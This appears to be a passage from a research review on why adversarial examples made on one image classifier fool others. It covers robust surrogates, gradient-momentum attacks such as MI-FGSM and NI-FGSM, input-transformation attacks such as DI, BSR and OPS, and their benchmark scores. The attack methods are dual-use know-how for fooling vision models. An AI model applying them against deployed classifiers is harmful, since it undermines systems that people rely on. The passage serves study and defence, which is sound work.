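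| Perturbation length the surrogate learned to resist | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 22.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 52.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 47.2 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

CLIP is a network trained to match photographs with captions. For the CNN victims, success peaked at about 0.1 and then fell, while the two transformers shown here were easier to fool with the more robust surrogate. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every victim they tested. They hypothesize that a very robust network ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary CNNs rely on, so an attack on it doesn't change those features.

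Gradients could also explain the same figures, because adversarial training also makes a network's loss smoother. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower bound on transfer that depends on, among other terms, the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's, and studies these two together. Springer's experiment changed the surrogate's features and smoothness at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports conflicting results on a separate question, the role of smoothness around the adversarial example itself.

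Recent results conflict on how widely the benefit extends. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better to diverse victims, and attributes this to features that correspond to visible objects. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds strong transfer only between robust classifiers. It also measured whether pairs of classifiers were sensitive in the same regions of the image. This similarity followed the same pattern as transfer, consistently positive between two robust classifiers and near zero if either was ordinary.

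Differences in the strength of adversarial training might explain the disagreement, given the peak that Springer and colleagues found. Among the robust classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as OPS, the strongest transfer attack in that comparison, so an elaborate attack added little when the models were already alike. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) supports the role of similarity by showing that training a surrogate to share features with a second network improved transfer to that network.

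### Do victims make the same mistake?

A high untargeted success rate does not show that the victim made the same mistake as the surrogate. Targeted attacks give better evidence, and Liu and colleagues found that theirs almost never transferred from one ordinary ImageNet network to another. But these results do not show how often untargeted examples cause identical mistakes.

Networks agree on the wrong label much more often in easier settings. Nakkiran's 52.1% is a rate of identical mistakes, but between networks that share an architecture and choose among ten labels. With a slightly robust surrogate, Springer and colleagues reached 78.8% agreement on VGG-16 with 1,000 labels. They also found that examples made on slightly robust surrogates substantially reproduced their feature changes in the victim's second-to-last layer, while examples made on ordinary surrogates did not. An ordinary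 surrogate's examples may therefore fool another network by changing a few vulnerable features, which is enough to displace the true label but not to determine which label replaces it.

### Overlapping subspaces

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many different perturbations of the same image work. A full step along the gradient raises the loss most, but a smaller rise may be enough to change the label. If a fraction α of the largest rise is enough, and the loss is close to linear, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions achieve it, or up to 25 when α = 0.2.

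On MNIST, an average of 44.28 such directions fooled one fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. When more directions work on each network, it is more likely that some work on both. Two CNNs had much less overlap: 15.18 directions worked on the first, and only 2.24 transferred to the second.

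Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance from a digit to each network's decision boundary. Along an adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 away, and a second network's boundary differed from it by only 0.32. Adversarially training the second network raised the difference to 0.63, still far too little to stop perturbations of length 5. But these perturbations are large, since one spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each by about 18% of its range, while the usual ImageNet limit is about 6%.

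*PubDef* (2023) examined perturbations from 264 combinations of surrogate and attack. Perturbations made under the maximum norm had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with those made under the Euclidean norm. Random perturbations would score close to zero, so the attacks share some direction, though most of each perturbation is not shared.

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Only the quadratic model could use this clue. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Two accurate, vulnerable models trained on the same images can therefore resist each other's adversarial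 examples if they rely on different patterns.

### A bound for several surrogates

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, imagine that training draws networks at random from a distribution of possible networks. L_P(x) is the average loss on an altered image x over that distribution. The attacker can only maximise the average over N surrogates, and ends up with some image x. If x* is the image within the budget that maximises L_P, the transferability error is

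TE = L_P(x*) − L_P(x)

For squared-error loss, L_P(x) equals the loss of the networks' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. More of either lowers the transferability error, but an attacker cannot always increase both. Their main theorem gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

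TE ≤ 4R + √[(18γβ²/N) · ln(2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ)]

R measures how freely the surrogates' losses can vary. It is the largest signed average loss that any image can produce when each surrogate gets a random plus or minus sign, averaged over the random signs. β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). H measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on each other, and equals 1 if they are independent. The limit falls with more surrogates, less dependence between their weights, and a smaller R. Simpler networks can reduce R.

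The theorem gives no useful upper limit on TE for the ensembles that attackers normally use. TE can never exceed β, but even with independent surrogates and the most favourable α and δ, the square root exceeds β · √(37.4/N). This makes it larger than β for 37 or fewer surrogates. Yao and colleagues used at most 18 in their main ensemble experiment. A falling upper limit also does not prove that the error itself falls.

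For fully connected networks, the paper's limit on R grows with the product of the layers' weight sizes, so it can become very large in deep networks. The main theorem also assumes that the victim comes from the same distribution as the surrogates, so it does not establish that attacks made on an ensemble of CNNs will transfer to a ViT. An extension allows the distributions to differ.

The experiments support using more surrogates. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used them to attack a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The attacks succeeded more often as they added networks. The support for diversity is weaker, because the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss in one set of experiments and about a hundred times smaller on CIFAR-10 in another.

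### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap but make different predictions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that several earlier accounts attribute failed transfer to a mismatch in the models' internal geometry, in either their gradients or their features.

If gradient alignment is the main cause, an experimenter with access to the victim and the surrogates should be able to rank the surrogates by comparing their gradients with the victim's on unaltered photographs, before running any attack. Alignment is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why examples from network A might fool B more often than examples from B fool A. Under this explanation, that difference must come from the size of the victim's gradient or the variability of the surrogate's loss.

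Only the feature explanation predicts that a new network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from mislabelled adversarial examples, and that it will learn less from examples that do not transfer. It also predicts that images altered against one network will stop fooling another of the same architecture if their training data or objectives lead the two networks to rely on different patterns. Networks that use the same patterns in the same way should make the same mistake.

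The subspace explanation is about how many directions work on both networks. It predicts that random mixtures of successful perturbations will also transfer, as they did on MNIST, but it doesn't predict which wrong label the victim will give. In Yao's theory, the upper limit on the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N with N surrogates, provided R shrinks at the same rate. The theory also predicts that adding near-copies of one network will help less than adding independently trained ones.

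## Why do iterative gradient attacks transfer poorly, and what does momentum change?

An attack that takes ten small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, fools the surrogate far more often than an attack that takes a single large step. In its plainest form, however, the iterative attack transfers worse to other models, and researchers have designed many gradient attacks to correct this.

### One step, ten steps and a random start

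FGSM and I-FGSM both start from the original photograph. FGSM spends the whole budget on one gradient, while I-FGSM computes a new gradient after every small step α. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, repeats the I-FGSM update from a random starting point within the budget:

x′₀ = x + u, with each value of u random between −ε and ε

I-FGSM with step size α = ε/T cannot move the image outside the ε budget in T steps, so it doesn't need to clip the perturbation to that budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD always needs this clipping because it starts from a random point and its step size can be chosen freely.

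The random start does not seem to help transfer. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, made examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on three other undefended networks. FGSM fooled these networks in 24.4% to 26.7% of cases, I-FGSM in 15.3% to 20.7%, and PGD in 13.1% to 17.3%. A random start can waste steps. If a value starts 12 above the original and its gradient is negative every time, ten steps of 1.6 leave it only 4 below the original, while I-FGSM would take it 16 below. Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD but define it as starting from the original photograph, which makes it I-FGSM.

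Iteration also hurts transfer in the Wang benchmark. I-FGSM fools the surrogate about twice as often as FGSM does, but its average success rate is lower (27.7% against 30.3%) and it does worse on all 12 other models. The largest gap is on VGG-16, where success drops from 54.6% with FGSM to 36.5% with I-FGSM.

### Overfitting the surrogate

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compare making an adversarial example to training a network. An attacker adjusts an image to fool the surrogate and hopes it will also fool new networks, much as a developer adjusts weights to fit training images and hopes the network will handle new ones. Fitting the surrogate too closely makes the image less likely to fool other networks, just as overfitting makes a network perform worse on new images.

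On this account, FGSM underfits and I-FGSM overfits. FGSM uses the gradient at the original photograph for the whole 16-unit step. The loss is not linear over that distance, so the attack fails on about half the benchmark images, even against the surrogate. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at every step, so it follows small irregularities in the surrogate's loss and may stop at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at all nearby points. Some of these maxima lie in small regions where the surrogate misclassifies the image but other networks classify it correctly.

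Dong and colleagues tested I-FGSM with 1 to 10 steps on Inception-v3, and its success on the other networks gradually fell as they added steps. Their attacks on several surrogates at once provide better evidence. If overfitting is the problem, using three surrogates should reduce it, because a pocket that exists in three networks is less likely to be a quirk of one. They took four undefended ImageNet networks, attacked three together and tested the images on the fourth. I-FGSM beat FGSM on every held-out network, for example by 72.1% to 45.7% on Inception-v3 and by 43.5% to 35.9% on ResNet-152. With a single surrogate, it had lost to FGSM in 10 of the 12 pairings of these networks.

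This result also weakens another explanation, that I-FGSM transfers poorly because it changes the image less. When the gradient for a pixel value keeps switching sign, I-FGSM's steps cancel and the value ends up well inside the budget, whereas FGSM uses the whole budget for every value except those at the ends of the pixel range. But with three surrogates, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM, even though its perturbation still could not be larger.

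### Momentum

Dong and colleagues proposed MI-FGSM, in which the attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting from g₀ = 0:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ), y)‖₁

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute values. Gradients at different steps differ greatly in size, and dividing by this sum stops one large gradient from swamping the rest. The number μ is the decay factor. If ĝ is the gradient after the division, repeated substitution gives

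gₜ₊₁ = ĝₜ + μĝₜ₋₁ + μ²ĝₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗĝ₀

With μ = 0, only the newest gradient remains, so the attack is I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all gradients count equally, and when μ is above 1, the oldest count most. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1.

For example, one pixel value might have normalised gradients of +0.6, −0.2, +0.5 and −0.3 over four steps, with a step size of 1.6 and μ = 1.

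| Step | Normalised gradient | Change so far, I-FGSM | Running total g | Change so far, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 0.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | +3.2 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.6 | 0.9 | +4.8 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | +6.4 |

I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so a weak −0.2 cancels a strong +0.6, and the value ends where it began. MI-FGSM adds up the gradients before taking the sign. The running total stays positive, and the value rises by 6.4 out of 255. With μ = 0.5, the totals would be 0.6, 0.1, 0.55 and −0.025, so the last step would lower the value, leaving it 3.2 above its start.

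In a real image, each normalised gradient is spread over 150,528 values, so a typical entry is far smaller than the 0.6 in the example, but multiplying all the entries by one constant leaves their signs unchanged. The example also holds the gradients fixed, whereas in an actual attack the two images would differ from the second step on, and so would their later gradients.

In Dong's experiments, momentum roughly doubled transfer without computing more gradients. Examples made on Inception-v3 in ten steps fooled Inception-v4 48.8% of the time, up from 22.8% with I-FGSM, and ResNet-152 35.6% of the time, up from 16.2%. Both attacks still fooled the surrogate every time. The researchers used this method on several surrogates to win the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. With a single surrogate, it remained weak against adversarially trained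 networks, fooling the most resistant one less than 16% of the time. In the Wang benchmark, MI-FGSM averages 38.3%, against 27.7% for I-FGSM.

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum stabilises the direction of the steps, which helps carry the image past poor local maxima. They measured the cosine similarity of successive updates and found it higher with momentum. This is weak support, because momentum updates follow a running total of gradients, and two consecutive totals are bound to be similar when they share all but one of their terms.

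They also mention a simpler possibility, that momentum makes the perturbation larger within the same budget because steadier directions cancel less. Zhao and colleagues found that this effect is considerable. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the perturbation grows, was 28.1 for PGD and 24.9 for MI-FGSM. These values correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 10.0 and 14.6, out of a maximum of 16.

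Perturbation size cannot explain all of the differences in transfer. NI-FGSM, described next, produced a smaller root-mean-square change than MI-FGSM in the same evaluation (about 12.7) but transferred better to three of the four undefended victim models. Variance tuning without momentum produced a change of about 11.1 and transferred better than MI-FGSM to all four, though it used many more gradients per image. An experimenter could measure how much of momentum's gain comes from size by scaling the I-FGSM and MI-FGSM perturbations to the same root mean square before testing them.

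### Looking ahead

An MI-FGSM attacker computes the gradient at the current image and then moves mostly where the old gradients point. Since the running total will carry the image in that direction anyway, Lin and colleagues compute the gradient a little further along. They took the idea from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a method for speeding up optimisation:

x_look = x′ₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(x_look), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(x_look), y)‖₁

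The step itself still starts from x′ₜ. In the pixel example, the value is +4.8 after three steps and the running total is 0.9. The attacker computes the fourth gradient at 4.8 + 1.6 × 0.9 = 6.24, then moves the value up or down by 1.6 from 4.8. If the loss has begun to fall at 6.24, the attacker can detect this from the new gradient one step early.

The formula works only if the gradients have a suitable scale. Dividing a gradient by the sum of its absolute values leaves entries with an average magnitude of 1/150,528, so the jump would shift a pixel by about a ten-thousandth of a grey level even after nine steps. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead raises the average magnitude to 1 and makes the jump noticeable. MI-FGSM doesn't have this problem because it uses only the sign of the running total.

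NI-FGSM, like MI-FGSM, needs one gradient per step. It averages 40.0% in the Wang benchmark, 1.7 points above MI-FGSM. Almost two thirds of that lead comes from two CNN victims, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, and NI-FGSM does slightly worse than MI-FGSM against DiffPure and NRP.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running total is the best direction in which to look. They replaced it with the gradient of the previous step alone:

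x_look = x′ₜ + α · (gradient from step t − 1)

Examples made on Inception-v3 with this "pre-gradient guided" attack fooled Inception-v4 60.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues later varied the number of past gradients used for looking ahead from 1 to 100. Transfer was best with a single gradient and fell as they included more. The likely reason, which Wang, Lin and colleagues had already proposed, is that older gradients were computed at points the image has since moved away from.

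The pre-gradient attack is labelled PI in Zhao's tables. The patch-wise PI-FGSM, which scores 44.7% in the Wang benchmark, is a different attack. It takes larger steps, and when the accumulated change to a pixel value exceeds the budget, it spreads the excess over the surrounding pixels. Compared with MI-FGSM, it raises success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 38.3% but lowers success on the transformer Swin from 28.1% to 20.6%. The benchmark does not include the pre-gradient attack, so readers cannot check Zhao's PI results against Wang's.

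### Averaging gradients around the image

Momentum combines gradients from successive positions of the image, while variance tuning averages gradients over N noisy copies of the current image. VMI-FGSM applies the momentum update to that average. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +0.3 at the current image because of a local irregularity, and −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.4 at four noisy copies. The plain gradient would push the pixel up, but the mean of the four, −0.15, pushes it down. VMI-FGSM computes N gradients per step, or N + 1 if the attacker also computes the plain gradient, which cancels out of the update.

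In enhanced momentum, or EMI-FGSM, Wang, Lin and colleagues place the sample points on a line instead of scattering them. The line runs through the current image in the direction of the previous step's average gradient, ḡₜ₋₁:

ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁), y)

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ḡₜ / ‖ḡₜ‖₁

EMI-FGSM uses 11 evenly spaced coefficients cᵢ between −7 and 7, so a ten-step attack takes 110 gradients per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. It averages 54.7% in the Wang benchmark, two points more than VMI-FGSM, but the difference varies widely between victims. EMI-FGSM leads by about 14 points on VGG-16 and trails by almost 7 on ViT.

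With a single sample, EMI-FGSM reduces to MI-FGSM. Wang, Lin and colleagues increased the number of samples while keeping the attack, the surrogate and the number of steps the same. Transfer rose quickly up to 11 samples and slowly after that, which is some of the clearest evidence that averaging over samples helps.

The position of the samples also affects transfer. Sampling along the running total instead of the last gradient gave considerably lower transfer. Sampling random points within one step size of the image gave considerably lower transfer to ordinary networks but slightly higher transfer to adversarially trained ones. The random points may also have been at different distances from the image than the points along the last gradient, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

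### Searching for flat maxima

Some attackers try to reach a flat maximum of the surrogate's loss, because it can transfer better than a sharp one. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a sharp peak, where it is 5 − d², and a flat peak, where it is 4 − d²/8, with d the distance from the peak in grey levels. An attacker who only wants the highest loss picks the sharp peak. Now suppose the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted 2 grey levels to one side. The image at the sharp peak then has a loss of 1.0 on the victim, so the true label keeps a probability of 37% and may still be the top prediction. The image at the flat peak has a loss of 3.5, which leaves the true label a probability of 3%.

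RAP, or reverse adversarial perturbation, puts this reasoning into the objective:

maximise over x′ the smallest value of L(f(x′ + n), y), over all n with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

The attacker looks for an image x′ whose loss stays high even after the small change n that lowers it most. At each step, they first search for n, then compute the gradient at x′ + n and use it to update x′ so that the loss rises. If the search for n takes K steps, each update of x′ requires K + 1 gradients. In the example, with εₙ = 2, the loss after the worst change is 1.0 at the sharp peak and 3.5 at the flat one, so the attacker chooses the flat peak.

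PGN penalises the size of the gradient instead, since the loss around a flat maximum changes slowly. The idea can be written as maximising

L(x′) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖₂

The gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, which has 150,528² entries and is far too large to compute. Wang and colleagues explain that PGN approximates it by finite differences, that is, from the change in the gradient between two nearby points. Let u be the gradient scaled to length 1 and h a short distance. The penalised gradient is then approximately

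(1 − λ/h) · ∇L(x′) + (λ/h) · ∇L(x′ − hu)

For λ between 0 and h, this is a weighted average of two gradients, one at the image and one at a point slightly downhill from it. PGN repeats the calculation at N random points near the image and averages the results, so each step requires computing 2N gradients.

MEF has the same max–min form as RAP, but the attacker looks for the worst neighbourhood instead of the worst single point, and estimates it by sampling. The attacker reuses the gradients from the outer search in the inner one, which avoids computing a second set.

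The table gives averages from the Wang benchmark, with and without the surrogate, and the gradients that each step requires.

| Attack | Main idea | Gradients per step | Average (%) | Without the surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full-size step | 1, once | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | Small steps | 1 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Running total of gradients | 1 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| NI-FGSM | Look-ahead along the total | 1 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
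| VMI-FGSM | Mean over noisy copies | N or N + 1 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| RAP | Worst nearby point | K + 1 | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | Mean along the last gradient | 11 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| PGN | Gradient penalty at random points | 2N | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | Worst nearby neighbourhood | About N | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Later attacks are not always better. Of the 21 gradient attacks that Wang and colleagues list after VMI-FGSM, ten score lower than it. AI-FGTM, which takes its step sizes from Adam, a standard training algorithm, and replaces the sign function with a smooth one, scores 36.3%. AdaMSI-FGM, which replaces the sign function with adaptive step sizes, scores 39.9%. Wang and colleagues think such cases suggest that earlier studies compared their methods unfairly. Comparing VMI-FGSM with AI-FGTM is also somewhat uneven, because VMI-FGSM computes many more gradients per step. But MI-FGSM, which computes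 one gradient per step, as AI-FGTM does, still beats AI-FGTM by two points.

### Is flatness the cause?

Wang and colleagues conclude that flat maxima tend to improve transfer, and the two best gradient attacks, MEF and PGN, are both designed to find them. But both also average over many points, so their scores don't show whether the flatness or the averaging is responsible.

Averaging favours flat maxima even when the attacker has no such aim. The mean gradient over noisy copies is the gradient of the mean loss over those copies. For one pixel with noise spread evenly between −r and r, the mean loss is approximately

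L(x′) + (r²/6) · L″(x′)

where L″ is the second derivative, which is strongly negative at a sharp peak. With r = 2, the sharp peak from the example averages 3.67 and the flat one 3.83. A VMI-FGSM attacker would therefore also prefer the flat peak, though by a much smaller margin than a RAP attacker. This makes "flatness" and "averaging" partly two descriptions of the same process.

The cleanest comparisons between attacks suggest that explicitly searching for flatness adds little. GNP penalises the gradient norm by finite differences, which takes two gradients per step, and averages 43.6%. IE-FGSM also computes two gradients per step, one at the current image and one slightly ahead, but it takes their mean and has no flatness term. It averages 43.1%, about the same as GNP. PGN has the same goal as GNP but scores 27 points more, so most of its advantage probably comes from its samples. RAP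 searches directly for the worst nearby point and does no better than EMI-FGSM.

GRA's results suggest the same. It averages gradients from sampled neighbours and damps values whose gradients keep switching sign, and it scores 67.9% on average, within three points of PGN. FGSRA, which chooses neighbours by frequency, averages 68.8%. These comparisons are not controlled, since the attacks also differ in how far from the image they sample and how they weight the results.

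MEF's results are harder to explain by averaging alone. It beats PGN by almost seven points, and by 18 on ViT, although it reuses gradients and so should need less computation for the same number of samples. Its choice of neighbourhoods may well matter. To separate the effects, a researcher would give several attacks the same number of gradients per step and the same sampling radius, add the flatness term to only some of them, and measure how flat the surrogate's loss is around the finished images. If flatness is the cause, images at flatter points should transfer better even among attacks that average the same number of gradients.

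### Do more steps help?

The evidence on long attacks suggests that running MI-FGSM for 110 steps would be a poor use of the 110 gradients that EMI-FGSM computes.

Wang and colleagues state that attacks which converge faster transfer better. They rely partly on experiments by Lin and colleagues, who ran MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM for 4 to 16 steps on Inception-v3. NI-FGSM transferred better at every step count tested and needed fewer steps to reach the same success rate. Zhao and colleagues ran the momentum attacks for longer and found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the pre-gradient attack all converged within 10 steps, and that further steps sometimes made them worse. They found the same pattern on other surrogates and when the victim was ViT or PubDef, a network trained to resist transfer attacks.

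The two findings are compatible if speed matters mainly because the experiments are short. When every attack stops at ten steps, as in the Wang benchmark, one that converges quickly has an advantage over one that is still improving. That advantage may not last. Zhao and colleagues report that NI-FGSM beat the pre-gradient attack only at the beginning. Fast success on the surrogate is also not a reliable sign of good transfer. I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time within ten steps, but it has the lowest average success rate of the 27 gradient attacks. AI-FGTM, another of the attacks that Wang and colleagues cite for their claim, scores below MI-FGSM in their own table.

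Momentum therefore seems to delay overfitting without preventing it. Dong and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's success rate held steady from 1 to 10 steps while I-FGSM's declined, but they stopped at about the point where Zhao's curves level off. The later decline may occur because many pixel values have reached the perturbation budget by then. Further steps would then mostly change values whose gradients are small or inconsistent, which are the most likely to reflect quirks of the surrogate.

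The curves also depend on the rule for setting the step size. With α = ε/T, a longer attack takes smaller steps, whereas with a fixed α it pushes more values against the limit. The best step count in one study may therefore not be the best in another. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps for every attack, which would show whether it has stopped too early or run too long.

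In Zhao's targeted-attack experiments, the success rates of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3% and still fell with more steps, while the pre-gradient attack eventually reached 9.4% on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack needs a more accurate direction, and that looking ahead by the latest gradient provides it.

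## Does varying the input help, and which variation helps most?

Variance tuning only adds noise to the image before computing a gradient. The attacks in this section make larger changes, such as resizing the image, darkening it, or cutting it into blocks and rearranging them. In the Wang benchmark, OPS is the only one of these attacks that beats MEF, the best gradient attack. OPS averages 91.2% and MEF averages 77.5%.

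### Why a changed view helps

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes the attacker's aim as

maximise over δ the mean of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random changes T, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where δ is the perturbation. Nobody can average over every possible change, so at each step the attacker draws N random changes and uses the mean gradient of the resulting input copies:

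ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢ(x′ₜ)), y)

The attack computes one gradient for each copy. It computes this gradient with respect to x′ₜ, the image before the change, so the software backpropagates through Tᵢ. For example, if Tᵢ shifts the image three columns to the right, the gradient at column 53 of the copy is applied to column 50 of the image.

Suppose the surrogate's first layer samples every second column, and fine vertical stripes fool it only when they fall on those columns. An attacker who always keeps the image in the same position may build up such stripes, which another network might ignore. If the attacker uses randomly shifted copies instead, the stripes raise the loss on only about half of the copies, so the attack adds more of the patterns that work in every position.

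The surrogate combined with a random input change can also be seen as a slightly different classifier. Averaging over changed copies of the input then resembles attacking several surrogates at once, but these classifiers all share the same weights, so averaging cannot remove every quirk of the surrogate.

### Resizing, darkening and mixing

DI, or diverse inputs, changes an image's size and position:

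T(x′) = pad(resize(x′)) with probability p, and x′ otherwise

Zhao and colleagues set p to 0.7 and enlarged the image by up to 10%. For example, the attack might enlarge a photograph from 224 to 235 pixels a side and pad it to 246. It splits the 11 extra rows at random between top and bottom. With four rows at the top, a detail in row 100 moves to about row 109.

DI usually draws one copy of the image per step. With momentum, the running total combines the gradients from successive copies, so even one copy per step provides some averaging.

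SI, or scale invariance, changes brightness, despite its name. The attacker averages over m copies whose pixel values have been divided by successive powers of two:

ḡ = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ / 2ⁱ), y), for i = 0 to m − 1

With m = 5, a pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 across the copies. The chain rule divides the darkest copy's gradient by 16 when it is computed with respect to the original image, so dark copies contribute less unless the surrogate is much more sensitive to them.

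Admix adds a faint picture from another category and keeps the original label:

ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ + η · zᵢ), y)

Here zᵢ is the added picture and η is its strength, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.2. At that strength, adding a pixel value of 150 to one of 100 gives 130. The published version of Admix also darkens each mixture as SI does. An attacker who mixes in three pictures and uses five brightness levels for each computes 15 gradients per step.

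All three attacks improve on plain MI-FGSM in the Wang benchmark. SI averages 47.9%, DI 49.6% and Admix 56.6%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

### Changing parts of the image separately

SIA, the structure invariant attack, splits the image into blocks and applies a different random change to each. The blocks stay in place, so the overall layout survives. BSR, or block shuffle and rotation, also moves the blocks. With N copies, each step of BSR starts by computing

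xᵢ = the blocks of x′ₜ, shuffled and rotated at random

ḡ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), y)

The attacker then uses ḡ in place of the single gradient in MI-FGSM.

Suppose BSR cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into four equal blocks and moves the top left block to the bottom right. Before rotation, the pixel at row 50 and column 60 moves to row 162 and column 172. To update the original pixel, the attack combines the surrogate's gradient at the new position with that pixel's gradients from the other copies.

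DeCoWA replaces the blocks with elastic warping, which stretches neighbouring parts of the image by slightly different amounts, and it limits this distortion. According to Wang and colleagues, the warping imitates how different models attend to different regions.

DeCoWA's results vary widely between victim models. It fools VGG-16 slightly more often than BSR does (98.7% against 96.8%), but it fools PiT much less often (63.9% against 79.9%). Among the 19 input attacks in the benchmark, DeCoWA has the third-highest average success rate but the lowest success rate on the surrogate, 92.6%.

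### Choosing the changes automatically

L2T, short for "learning to transform", starts with a pool of operations and a probability for each. At every step, the attacker draws combinations of operations, updates the adversarial example using the transformed images, and adjusts the probabilities. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes this as two nested optimisations, one over the image and one over the probabilities. Solving both fully at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates the best probabilities with a single adjustment.

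The table shows success rates from the Wang benchmark, with MI-FGSM as the baseline.

| Attack | Change to each copy | Average (%) | Without the surrogate (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 38.3 | 33.1 | 14.5 |
| SI | Brightness | 47.9 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| DI | Size and position | 49.6 | 45.6 | 27.5 |
| Admix | Another picture mixed in | 56.6 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| SIA | Separate changes to blocks | 71.1 | 68.8 | 50.0 |
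| BSR | Blocks shuffled and rotated | 74.0 | 71.9 | 54.3 |
| DeCoWA | Elastic warping | 74.4 | 72.9 | 59.8 |
| L2T | Learned combinations | 76.4 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| OPS | Random combinations and noise | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.6 |

Learning how to vary the input doesn't guarantee a high score. ATTA trains a network to imitate the transformation that best removes the perturbation, then computes gradients through that network. It averages 40.2%, less than two points above MI-FGSM. LPM searches for a mask that hides the regions the surrogate relies on most, and averages 39.7%.

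The order of the four attacks ranked between Admix and OPS is also uncertain. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. SIA beat BSR on all seven other undefended networks, but in the Wang benchmark BSR beats SIA on all 12 models other than the surrogate. In the ResNet-18 test, DeCoWA and L2T were nearly tied, averaging 78.9% and 79.0% over the seven networks.

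### What OPS does and what it costs

Guo and colleagues' attack, OPS, combines random noise with random operations. The operations include standard data augmentations, SI's brightness changes and DI's resizing, and OPS can chain up to four of them. The maximum noise ranges from half to three times the perturbation budget, or 8 to 48 out of 255. OPS adds this noise only to the copies, so the final perturbation stays within the budget.

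At each step, OPS draws Nₑ noise patterns. For each pattern it draws Nₚ operations, and it adds the gradient of the unchanged image:

ḡ = [∇ₓL(f(x′ₜ), y) + Σⱼ Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(opₖ(x′ₜ + δⱼ)), y)] / (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1)

Here δⱼ is a noise pattern and opₖ is an operation. The attack then uses the mean gradient in the usual momentum update. With the default of five patterns and five operations, each step takes 26 gradients, so a ten-step attack takes 260 per image. Guo and colleagues also tested settings of 10 by 10 and 30 by 30, which take 101 and 901 gradients per step.

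These settings make a large difference. In the ResNet-18 test, OPS averaged 81.1% on the seven other undefended networks with 26 gradients per step, 88.1% with 101 and 91.3% with 901. At its default setting, OPS leads L2T by only about two points.

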